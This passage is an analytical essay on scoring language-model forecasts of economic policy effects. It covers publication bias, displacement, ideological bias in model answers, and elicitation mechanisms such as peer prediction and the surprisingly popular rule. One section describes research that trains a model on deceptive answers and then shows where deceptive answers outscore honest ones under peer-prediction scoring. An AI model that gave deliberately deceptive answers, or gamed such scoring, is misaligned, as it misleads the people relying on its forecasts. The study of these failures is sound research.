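Forecasting new trials avoids much of the selection in published research, but researchers still decide which results to release. Hoces de la Guardia (2024) found no available results for 58 per cent of the hypotheses in a sample from the American Economic Association's trial registry. Unfinished studies explain little of this, since results were missing for 49 per cent of hypotheses even when the study had produced a paper. Null results were less likely to be published.

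Suppose economists register 100 hypotheses. Tests of forty find gains averaging 0.20 standard deviations, and tests of the other sixty find gains averaging zero, so the overall mean is 0.08. If researchers release 24 of the forty results and 18 of the sixty, the released results average 0.11, and a model scored on them does best by forecasting 0.11. Vivalt's sample has the same weakness because it includes only questions with a reported result. Opus wrote 14,103 questions from the plans, and Vivalt could match 5,307 of them to a result, though many of the others may have been combinations of group and outcome that the researchers never meant to report.

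Registered trials are also unusual: Abrams, Libgober and List found in *Research Registries* that over 90 per cent of randomised trials in economics are not registered. Vivalt chose trials with detailed plans, and models tended to forecast better when the plan was longer. A minister who has only a two-line description of a proposed subsidy should therefore expect errors larger than 0.053.

A trial measures effects only over the period its researchers follow. Card and colleagues found that job programmes had much larger effects after two years than in the first year. A model may therefore forecast a training trial's one-year result perfectly and still give a minister a poor idea of the programme's value. Some of Vivalt's papers come from trials registered as early as 2018, so this kind of test can include long follow-ups, but a developer would have to wait a decade to learn a programme's ten-year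 effects.

A policy at national scale can also cause displacement that an ordinary trial misses. To measure this, Crépon and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, designed an experiment on job-placement help for young, educated French jobseekers. They first randomly set the share of eligible jobseekers to be assigned to the programme in each of 235 local labour markets, at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. They then randomly chose the individuals within each market.

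In an invented example, 15 per cent of jobseekers find work in markets without the programme. In markets where half are offered help, 16 per cent of those with an offer find work and 14 per cent of those without. An ordinary trial inside one of these markets would show a gain of two points, even though total employment hasn't changed. A model that forecast a two-point gain would match the trial result but overstate the policy's effect on total employment by two points. *Are Active Labor Market Policies Directed at Firms Effective?* cites the French experiment as evidence that displacement can be substantial, especially in weak labour markets.

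Finally, some policies can't be tested in randomised trials. Of the 39 studies that Vivalt began with, 37 were randomised. The other two, on school phone bans and on restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food assistance, compared changes over time between places that adopted the policy and places that didn't. Two studies are too few to show how well a model forecasts the effects of policies that can't be randomised, let alone one like leaving the European Union. Vivalt argues that forecasts may still help in these cases, because the alternative is usually a less informed human guess. That seems reasonable, although the evidence for it comes almost entirely from policies that can be randomised.

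### Scoring against the sign in a journal

Journal articles cover many more policies, including those that nobody can randomise. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. For each finding, the model was given a treatment, an outcome and a paragraph of context, and classified the effect as positive, negative, not significant or mixed. An answer was correct if it matched the article's own result.

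Lee and colleagues tested whether models do better when the result suits one side of politics. They asked four language models, without showing them the result, which sign a supporter of government intervention would expect and which sign a supporter of free markets would expect. The effect of a minimum wage on employment is a typical case where the two differ. By majority vote, the models judged that the two sides would differ on 1,056 findings, which Lee and colleagues call contested. Two economics professors checked 126 of the classifications, and one accepted 94 per cent of them and the other 98 per cent.

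| Average accuracy | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontested findings | 74.5% | 63.8% |
| All contested findings | 60.8% | 51.7% |
| Contested, published sign fits pro-intervention expectations (507) | 72.5% | 66.1% |
| Contested, published sign fits pro-market expectations (371) | 64.1% | 51.9% |

(The other 178 contested findings fit neither side's expectation, and models did worst on those.)

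Closed models were 8.5 points more accurate when the published sign matched pro-intervention expectations, and open models were 14.2 points more accurate. The gap ran in this direction for 17 of the 20 models. It was slightly reversed for Claude Opus 4.6 (3.3 points), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.9) and Gemini 3 Flash (0.4). The average gap was 20.2 points in healthcare but only 1.0 in trade. When Lee and colleagues compared findings of similar difficulty, the overall average gap fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points.

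Models in this test predict something close to a study's verdict, because the instructions define a positive effect as one that is positive and statistically significant. A small real effect that a study was too imprecise to detect therefore counts as "none". The articles were also public before the test, so a model may have memorised some of them. Lee and colleagues list separating memory from reasoning as future work. The same doubt applies to an earlier test described in *Simulating Public Opinion*, in which GPT-4 picked the right outcome for about 78 per cent of 319 published field experiments. It did worse on studies about gender and studies conducted outside the West.

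### When the labels are wrong

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that selection in the literature may have skewed the signs of published effects. Researchers' politics might contribute, though the evidence is disputed. A small example shows how wrong labels would affect the test.

In a hypothetical set of 100 contested questions, the true sign fits pro-intervention expectations for 50 and pro-market expectations for the other 50. If journals report 95 correctly but publish the opposite sign for five of the pro-market cases, an answer key based on the journals will have 55 pro-intervention labels and 45 pro-market labels.

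| Model | Accuracy on intervention labels | Accuracy on market labels | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right about the effect | 90.9% | 100% | −9.1 points |
| Always predicts the published sign | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Wrong about ten market-favouring truths, including the five misreported ones | 100% | 88.9% | +11.1 points |

The model that is always right matches 50 of the 55 intervention labels and appears to favour markets. A perfect consensus forecaster appears unbiased. The last model does lean towards intervention. Its gap would be 20 points with correct labels, but the misreported signs reduce it by almost half. If journals had instead misreported five true signs that favoured intervention, the model that is always right would have a gap of +9.1 points, close to the closed models' average. The gap alone therefore can't distinguish a biased model from biased labels.

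The first kind of error could explain why a few strong models show a small market advantage. Lee and colleagues note that the most recent releases tend to move in that direction. These models may have lost an earlier lean, or they may be right about some effects that journals reported incorrectly. Opus 4.6's 3.3-point advantage is consistent with either explanation.

Errors of the second kind are a poor explanation for the main result, because wrong labels lower the scores of accurate models the most. Suppose there are only two possible answers and a tenth of the market labels are wrong. A model that is right about the effect 90 per cent of the time would score eight points lower because of those labels, while one that is right 60 per cent of the time would score only two points lower, since its mistakes often coincide with the journal's. The closed models, which were more accurate, should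 then have the larger gap, but Lee and colleagues found the larger gap in the open models.

Wrong labels also can't explain differences between equally capable models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 68.6 per cent on the pro-intervention signs, but Haiku scored 55.8 per cent on the pro-market signs and Sonnet 69.5. Both answered the same questions against the same labels, so the 14-point difference must come from the models, though it doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

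Much of the average gap may have a simpler explanation, which is that models guess pro-intervention signs about as often as those signs are published. Of the 878 published signs that fit one side's expectations or the other's, 57.7 per cent fit the pro-intervention side, and the models chose that side 59.5 per cent of the time. A model that got 36 per cent of the signs right without guessing, and guessed the rest by picking the pro-intervention sign 57.7 per cent of the time, would score 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.577, or 73 per cent, on the pro-intervention signs and 63 per cent on the pro-market ones. The closed models averaged 72.5 and 64.1 per cent. If the model got only 18 per cent right without guessing, it would score 65 and 53 per cent, compared with 66.1 and 51.9 for the open models.

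Such a model has learned how often published results confirm each side's expectation, and its errors are split equally between the two sides. Real models could also answer "none" or "mixed", so the match is approximate. Their errors leaned slightly towards intervention. The share of errors with the pro-intervention sign exceeded the share with the pro-market sign by an average of 2.3 percentage points among closed models and 7.3 among open models.

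Guessing at that rate is sensible if government intervention really does work as its supporters expect in 57.7 per cent of the cases economists study. If the figure instead reflects journals favouring such findings, the model has learned the field's bias. The published signs can't show which is true, but new trials could. A developer could classify Vivalt's questions the way Lee and colleagues classified theirs, then check whether forecasts exceed results more often on policies that one side favours. If a tenth of the 1,459 questions were contested, as in the journal data, the test would have about 146 questions from at most 36 papers.

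## Scoring answers when no truth is available

New trials can check a model's forecasts only for policies that someone can test. For other policies, a developer could score forecasts against one another instead. Economists and computer scientists have designed many ways to do this, mostly to get honest answers from survey respondents, reviewers and people who label data. Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 of them in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and gives the causal effects of policies as one possible use.

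Methods for scoring answers without a known truth pay each person based on what other people answer, so some of them pay people to predict the consensus. Others can reward a minority that knows better, but none can correct an error that every participant shares.

### From matching answers to predicting them

The simplest method pays people when their answers match. Lehmann describes a computer game that showed two players the same picture and rewarded them for typing the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Similarly, if an economist knows that a job-training trial missed displacement but expects her colleagues to report the trial's gain of three points, she earns more by reporting three than by reporting her own estimate of two.

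Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays people for answers that help to predict other people's answers. Suppose economists first agree that a subsidy has a 50 per cent chance of working, and each then sees private evidence that is right 80 per cent of the time. An economist with favourable evidence should think there is a 68 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) that a colleague's evidence is also favourable. If her evidence is unfavourable, she should put that chance at 32 per cent. The organiser asks her only for a yes or no, converts it into the matching probability, and uses the Brier score to compare that probability with her colleague's answer.

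If an economist's evidence is favourable and her colleague is honest, an honest yes has an expected score of 0.22 and a false no has one of 0.35, where lower is better. Honesty is therefore a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying while everyone else is honest. This result assumes that the economists have the same prior beliefs and update them in the same way, and that the organiser knows those beliefs.

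The economists can get better scores by colluding. If they all answer no whatever their evidence, the organiser reads each answer as a 32 per cent forecast of something that never happens, and everyone scores 0.10. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, which Lehmann describes, participants soon coordinated on false answers that paid more, while people paid a flat fee were more honest. The game was simple and the same people played it many times, so collusion may be less of a problem elsewhere.

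A shared bias can lead peer prediction to reward wrong answers even if nobody colludes. Suppose the economists' private evidence consists of trial results, and every trial misses displacement. The evidence then points 80 per cent of the time to the trials' average finding, which may differ from the subsidy's actual effect. The probabilities and payments above stay the same. Peer prediction rewards economists for revealing whatever their evidence has in common, which matches the subsidy's actual effect only if their errors are independent.

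### Training language models by peer prediction

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt peer prediction to language models that write free-form answers. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely a participant was to give its answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read receives

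log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer).

An answer's score is positive if it made the other participant's answer easier to predict. Adding up these scores over all pairs of participants gives a ranking, and training can then make a model more likely to write answers like the highest-ranked ones.

The method relies on people who know more being able to guess what people who know less will say, but not the reverse. In a talk about the work, Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with the puzzle of how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The right answer is four, although three seems obvious. The puzzle appeared in the 1982 SAT, the American college admissions test, and the person who set it got the answer wrong. Someone who knows that the answer is four can guess that other people will say three, but someone who says three has no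 reason to expect anyone to say four.

For the main experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate, and then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high and one low peer-prediction score. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

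Qiu and colleagues think a weak expert works because it can't solve the problem alone and must rely on the answer it reads, so an honest answer helps it much more than a deceptive one. With a stronger expert, the scores could favor incorrect responses. In another test, the correlation between a response's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers, but a developer working on policy effects may not have such a set.

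They prove that if all the participants and experts share the same prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff. A second theorem gives an approximate version for large, diverse groups whose priors differ. Both theorems count participants as honest if they report their own answers, and neither proof depends on whether those answers are true. A model that sincerely believes the trials' three points are the true effect is honest in this sense, even if it is wrong.

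The experiments fit this reading. Peer prediction restored the accuracy of a model that had learned to deceive, but the same training had little effect on ordinary models. The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied widely by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this is because models' priors differ less in science. The high correlation in mathematics may not hold for policy questions.

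The scores also depend on how many participants are deceptive. When at least two of four were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert gave the deceptive answers higher scores than the honest ones, though a much smaller expert often still gave the honest ones higher scores. If a majority is sincerely wrong, its answers might well also score higher than correct ones.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

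In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), each person gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. The organiser pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted on average, and also pays for accurate predictions. The organiser doesn't need to know anyone's prior to calculate these payments.

This encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes that a subsidy works will expect more people to agree than a sceptic will, and so can expect "it works" to be a more common answer than people predict on average. Honesty is an equilibrium if the crowd is large and its members share a prior. As with peer prediction, there are also dishonest equilibria in which people score at least as well.

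Most of the human experiments that Lehmann reviews assure people that honest answers will earn the most, without explaining the scoring. This assurance alone seems to help. In a study by Barrage and Lee, 40 per cent of participants voted to donate to a public good when the donation was real, and 81 per cent said they would when it was hypothetical. The assurance reduced the hypothetical figure to 66 per cent. A survey of economists could use the same method to get franker answers on subjects such as the minimum wage, where economists can lose friends over an unpopular view. The survey would then measure the consensus more accurately, but it wouldn't show whether the consensus is correct.

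The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec and colleagues published in 2017, uses the same two questions to choose an answer. The organiser picks whichever answer received more votes than people predicted on average. Suppose a claim that a subsidy adds more than two points is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, 90 of 100 economists will vote yes. If it is false, 60 will vote yes because they have overlooked displacement. An economist who votes yes should think the claim 60 per cent likely to be true and expect 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 yes votes. One who votes no should think it 20 per cent likely to be true and expect 66 yes votes.

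| | Actual yes votes | Average prediction | Majority | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 90 | 76.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Claim is false | 60 | 73.2 | Yes | No |

The majority says yes in both cases, but the surprisingly popular answer is right each time. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains the rule in terms of possible worlds. To interpret 60 yes votes, the organiser needs to know how many to expect if the claim were true, and the predictions contain that information. According to *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021), the rule provably finds the right answer as the crowd grows, even when the majority is wrong. A developer who used it to make labels could therefore avoid reproducing the consensus, provided enough economists had noticed the problem.

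If none of them had, the number of yes votes would depend on what the trials found. Suppose the true gain is 1.5 points but the trials' estimate is 2.5. If ninety economists vote yes, more than the average prediction of about 77, the rule would select a false claim.

The rule also fails when respondents can predict the vote accurately. Once a poll has shown that economists split 60 to 40 on a policy, they can predict a similar split next time. Neither answer will be much more popular than expected, even if the minority is right.

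### Crowds of language models

A developer could replace the economists with language models, which can answer both questions thousands of times at little cost. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) collected 25 answers from each of five open models to yes-or-no questions. They compared five ways of combining the answers: majority voting, the surprisingly popular rule and three rules that weight answers by stated confidence or predicted popularity. No method was consistently more accurate than a single answer, and all five performed at chance on questions about events after the models' training data ended.

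On a small set of expert-level questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80 per cent of the time. The surprisingly popular rule needs a minority of models that answer correctly and also predict that the majority will be wrong, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues seldom found such a minority. When the models were uncertain, they were better at predicting one another's answers than at identifying the truth.

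Part of the reason is that the models make the same mistakes. Similar training data presumably explains some of this. But when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, some pairs still agreed more often than chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. Newer models may well forecast better than these five, but their mistakes won't necessarily be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

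These results are compatible with the success of peer prediction, because Qiu and colleagues mostly tried to catch models that had been told or trained to deceive, whereas Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied models that were answering as well as they could. A model trained on published trials that miss displacement is also answering as well as it can when it makes the resulting error.

### Predicting a skilled group's forecast

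In reciprocal scoring, forecasters knowingly predict other people's forecasts. Karger and colleagues divide forecasters with good track records into two teams and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. They hope that the best way to predict what skilled forecasters will say is to work out the right answer.

In their mathematical model, a forecaster who reports *f* loses

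α(f − θ)² + π(f − f̄)²,

where θ is the effect, f̄ is the average of the others' forecasts, α measures how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. Her best report is a weighted average of what she believes about θ and what she expects f̄ to be. Karger and colleagues assume that each forecaster sees an independent, unbiased estimate of θ. Her own estimate is then her best guess at both quantities, so she reports it.

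If the estimates share a bias that no one knows about, everyone reports the biased figure. Suppose instead that everyone sees an estimate of three points, but half of them know that displacement makes it a point too high. If these informed forecasters care ten times as much about the prize as about the truth, they will report 2.83, although they believe the effect is two. A language model trained only on the prize gives the truth no weight (an α of zero), so in their position it would report three. If everyone knew about the bias, people who cared at all about the truth would settle on two, but copies of such a model could settle on any number and earn the full reward.

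Karger and colleagues anticipate this worry and argue that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect biased answers from each other, and that large teams will find most of the relevant information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 per cent. But the records come from questions with observable answers, so they can't show whether forecasters are biased about effects that nobody observes. And 50 people who read the same reviews don't have independent chances of noticing what the reviews leave out.

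The method did well on questions that could be checked. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten things that would be known within a month, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. Some competed for a prize based on the outcomes, some for a prize based on the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters" (people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments), and the rest for a prize drawn at random. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the third. The first group did slightly better than the second when scored on their full range of forecasts.

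Lehmann objects that participants were predicting a panel more skilled than themselves, which makes it easier to treat the panel's answer as a stand-in for the truth. Two equally skilled teams might behave differently. The questions also gave the panel little chance to develop the lasting bias that a research field can have.

In a second study, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated in summer 2020 how 13 American policies would change the number of COVID-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that the method gives stable results, but forecasters who shared a mistake would agree just as closely.

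The tournament included two forecasts that could later be checked, of total deaths in 2020 and in 2021 without any new policy. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, while the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but there had already been almost 317,000 deaths by the end of September. These errors don't show that the policy estimates were wrong, but they show that skilled forecasters scored in this way can be wrong as a group. In a survey afterwards, seven of the 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, by about 15 per cent on average.

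A trusted researcher can take the place of the second team. An experiment on the prediction platform Foretold used Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the claims in books. Forecasters predicted what she would conclude about statements on the Industrial Revolution, and she then investigated a random sample of the statements. Forecasters recruited through effective altruism and forecasting circles scored about as well as someone who gives 70 per cent to outcomes that happen. They predicted her conclusions far better than she had before doing the research, while paid crowdworkers did no better than she had.

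The experiment was small, and Van Nostrand may have been easier to predict because she saw some of the forecasters' comments before reaching her conclusions. The results suggest that a crowd can cheaply extend one person's judgement to more questions. The crowd would also reproduce any mistakes she tends to make, because forecasters earn more by predicting them.

### Markets that settle on their own final price

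A prediction market normally pays traders when an event happens or fails to happen. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that pays them according to its own last forecast. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. If the final forecast is *r*, a trader who moved the market from *q*₀ to *q* receives

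r log(q/q₀) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

The last few traders get a flat fee instead, because the final forecast comes too soon after theirs. Without this rule, a trader could profit by misleading the person whose forecast determines her payment.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium if enough traders come between each paid trader and the final trader. Traders earn nothing by colluding to repeat the same number, because none of them moves the market. The proof assumes that traders are rational and share a prior, and that each has some private information that is independent of everyone else's given the truth.

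The last assumption fails if all the trials fail to measure displacement. Suppose a market stands at 70 per cent on whether a subsidy meets the standard, and a trader who knows about displacement moves it to 50. If later traders move it to 81, she loses 0.18, while someone who had moved it from 70 to 80 would have gained 0.03.

The sceptic can do better if later traders learn from her forecast, as the theory assumes. But suppose her evidence divides the odds by eight, and each later trader brings another favourable trial and doubles the odds, as would be right if the trials were independent. Three such traders return the market to where it was. In the proof, later traders protect the market from a trader who lies by cancelling the effect of her forecast in this way, but when traders share an error, they also cancel a forecast that corrects it.

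Srinivasan and colleagues mention that the organiser can put trusted people at the end of the market. If the organiser gave those people the results of a study that measured displacement, earlier traders would have a reason to predict such results. The design would then depend on someone having better evidence, as an ordinary answer key does. Srinivasan and colleagues leave tests with real traders to future work.

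### Better labels from the same literature

A developer who can't get better evidence for every policy can still use the existing literature more carefully, most directly by replacing each pooled estimate with a bias-corrected one. This requires an analyst and many studies, including some precise ones, and it doesn't remove errors that all the studies share. The choice of correction also introduces a new error. For the effect of currency unions on trade, one defensible method gives an increase of 1.2 per cent and another gives about 48 per cent. Training a model on both with a squared-error penalty would teach it to answer about 25 per cent, which neither method supports. Stating the method in the question avoids this, but someone still has to decide which method's answer to give the minister.

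A second fix is to give more weight to large preregistered studies, which leave less room for selective reporting. Suppose a developer has 900 labels that are one point too high and 100 unbiased labels from preregistered studies, and the model can't predict from a question which kind of label it has. The last column gives the effective number of labels, which is how many equally weighted labels would average out noise as well as the weighted set does.

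| Weight on each preregistered label | Bias in the model's answers | Effective number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 points | 1,000 |
| 9 | 0.50 points | 360 |
| 81 | 0.10 points | 123 |

Reducing the bias therefore reduces precision. The weights also stop working if the model can tell the two kinds of question apart, because it can then learn the biased answer for one kind and the unbiased answer for the other. A developer can use this by stating each label's source during training and, after training, asking every question as though a large preregistered study would answer it. The forecast will be least reliable for policies unlike those covered by preregistered studies, and it will still miss displacement if those studies do.

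Training a model on the field's credence instead of a yes-or-no verdict removes the rounding error but leaves field bias. If economists will end up 80 per cent confident in a claim that has a 50 per cent chance of being true, a model trained on their verdict has an expected Brier score of 0.50 against the truth. A model trained on their credence scores 0.34, and the correct forecast of 50 per cent would score 0.25.

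The drawback is that someone has to ask experts for probabilities, since published reviews rarely state them. It is also hard to design payments that reward honest answers. The Bayesian truth serum works only for categorical answers, and Lehmann notes that a related method, the Bayesian market, would need about a hundred yes-or-no questions to measure one probability finely.

### Separate outputs for the effect and the field's view

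A developer can also train a model to give two numbers, one for the effect and one for what the field will conclude, and score only the second against the consensus. If *C* is the field's later estimate, *T* is a better measurement of the effect, and *m* with a subscript is the model's answer to each question, the penalty is

(C − m_C)² + w(T − m_T)².

The second term applies only to policies for which *T* exists, and *w* sets how much those policies count. Without any such policies, the reward would not score the effect output, and the developer would have no reason to trust that output.

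So the design needs a set of policies whose effects researchers have measured unusually well. If the gap between *C* and *T* varies from policy to policy with a standard deviation of one point, 25 such policies are enough to estimate the average gap with a standard error of 0.2 points, and 100 reduce the error to 0.1. A developer who suspects that the bias depends on a policy's politics needs that many policies for each political leaning. The developer should hold some back from training to check that the effect output predicts *T* better than the consensus output does. If it doesn't, both outputs may just be forecasting the consensus.

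Unlike the other repairs, this one gives the minister both a forecast of the truth and a forecast of the expert consensus. The difference between them is the model's estimate of the field's bias, which economists can examine and dispute. The consensus forecast is also useful if she wants to know how reviewers will later judge her decision.

Researchers choose which policies to measure well, and these may differ from the policies that a government asks about. Selecting policies at random would help. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when only a random few forecasts will ever be checked. A government could collect forecasts for 100 policies, then draw five at random and evaluate them with a design that measures displacement. Human forecasters who didn't know which five it would draw would do best to be honest about all 100. For a model, counting each checked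 forecast 20 times gives the same expected reward as checking them all, though a reward based on only five labels is very noisy.

Such evaluations are expensive because they may have to cover hundreds of local labour markets, as the French experiment on displacement did. Nobody can test some policies, such as leaving the European Union, so a lottery can't select them for evaluation. A model that recognises these untestable policies could always give the consensus answer about them without losing any reward.
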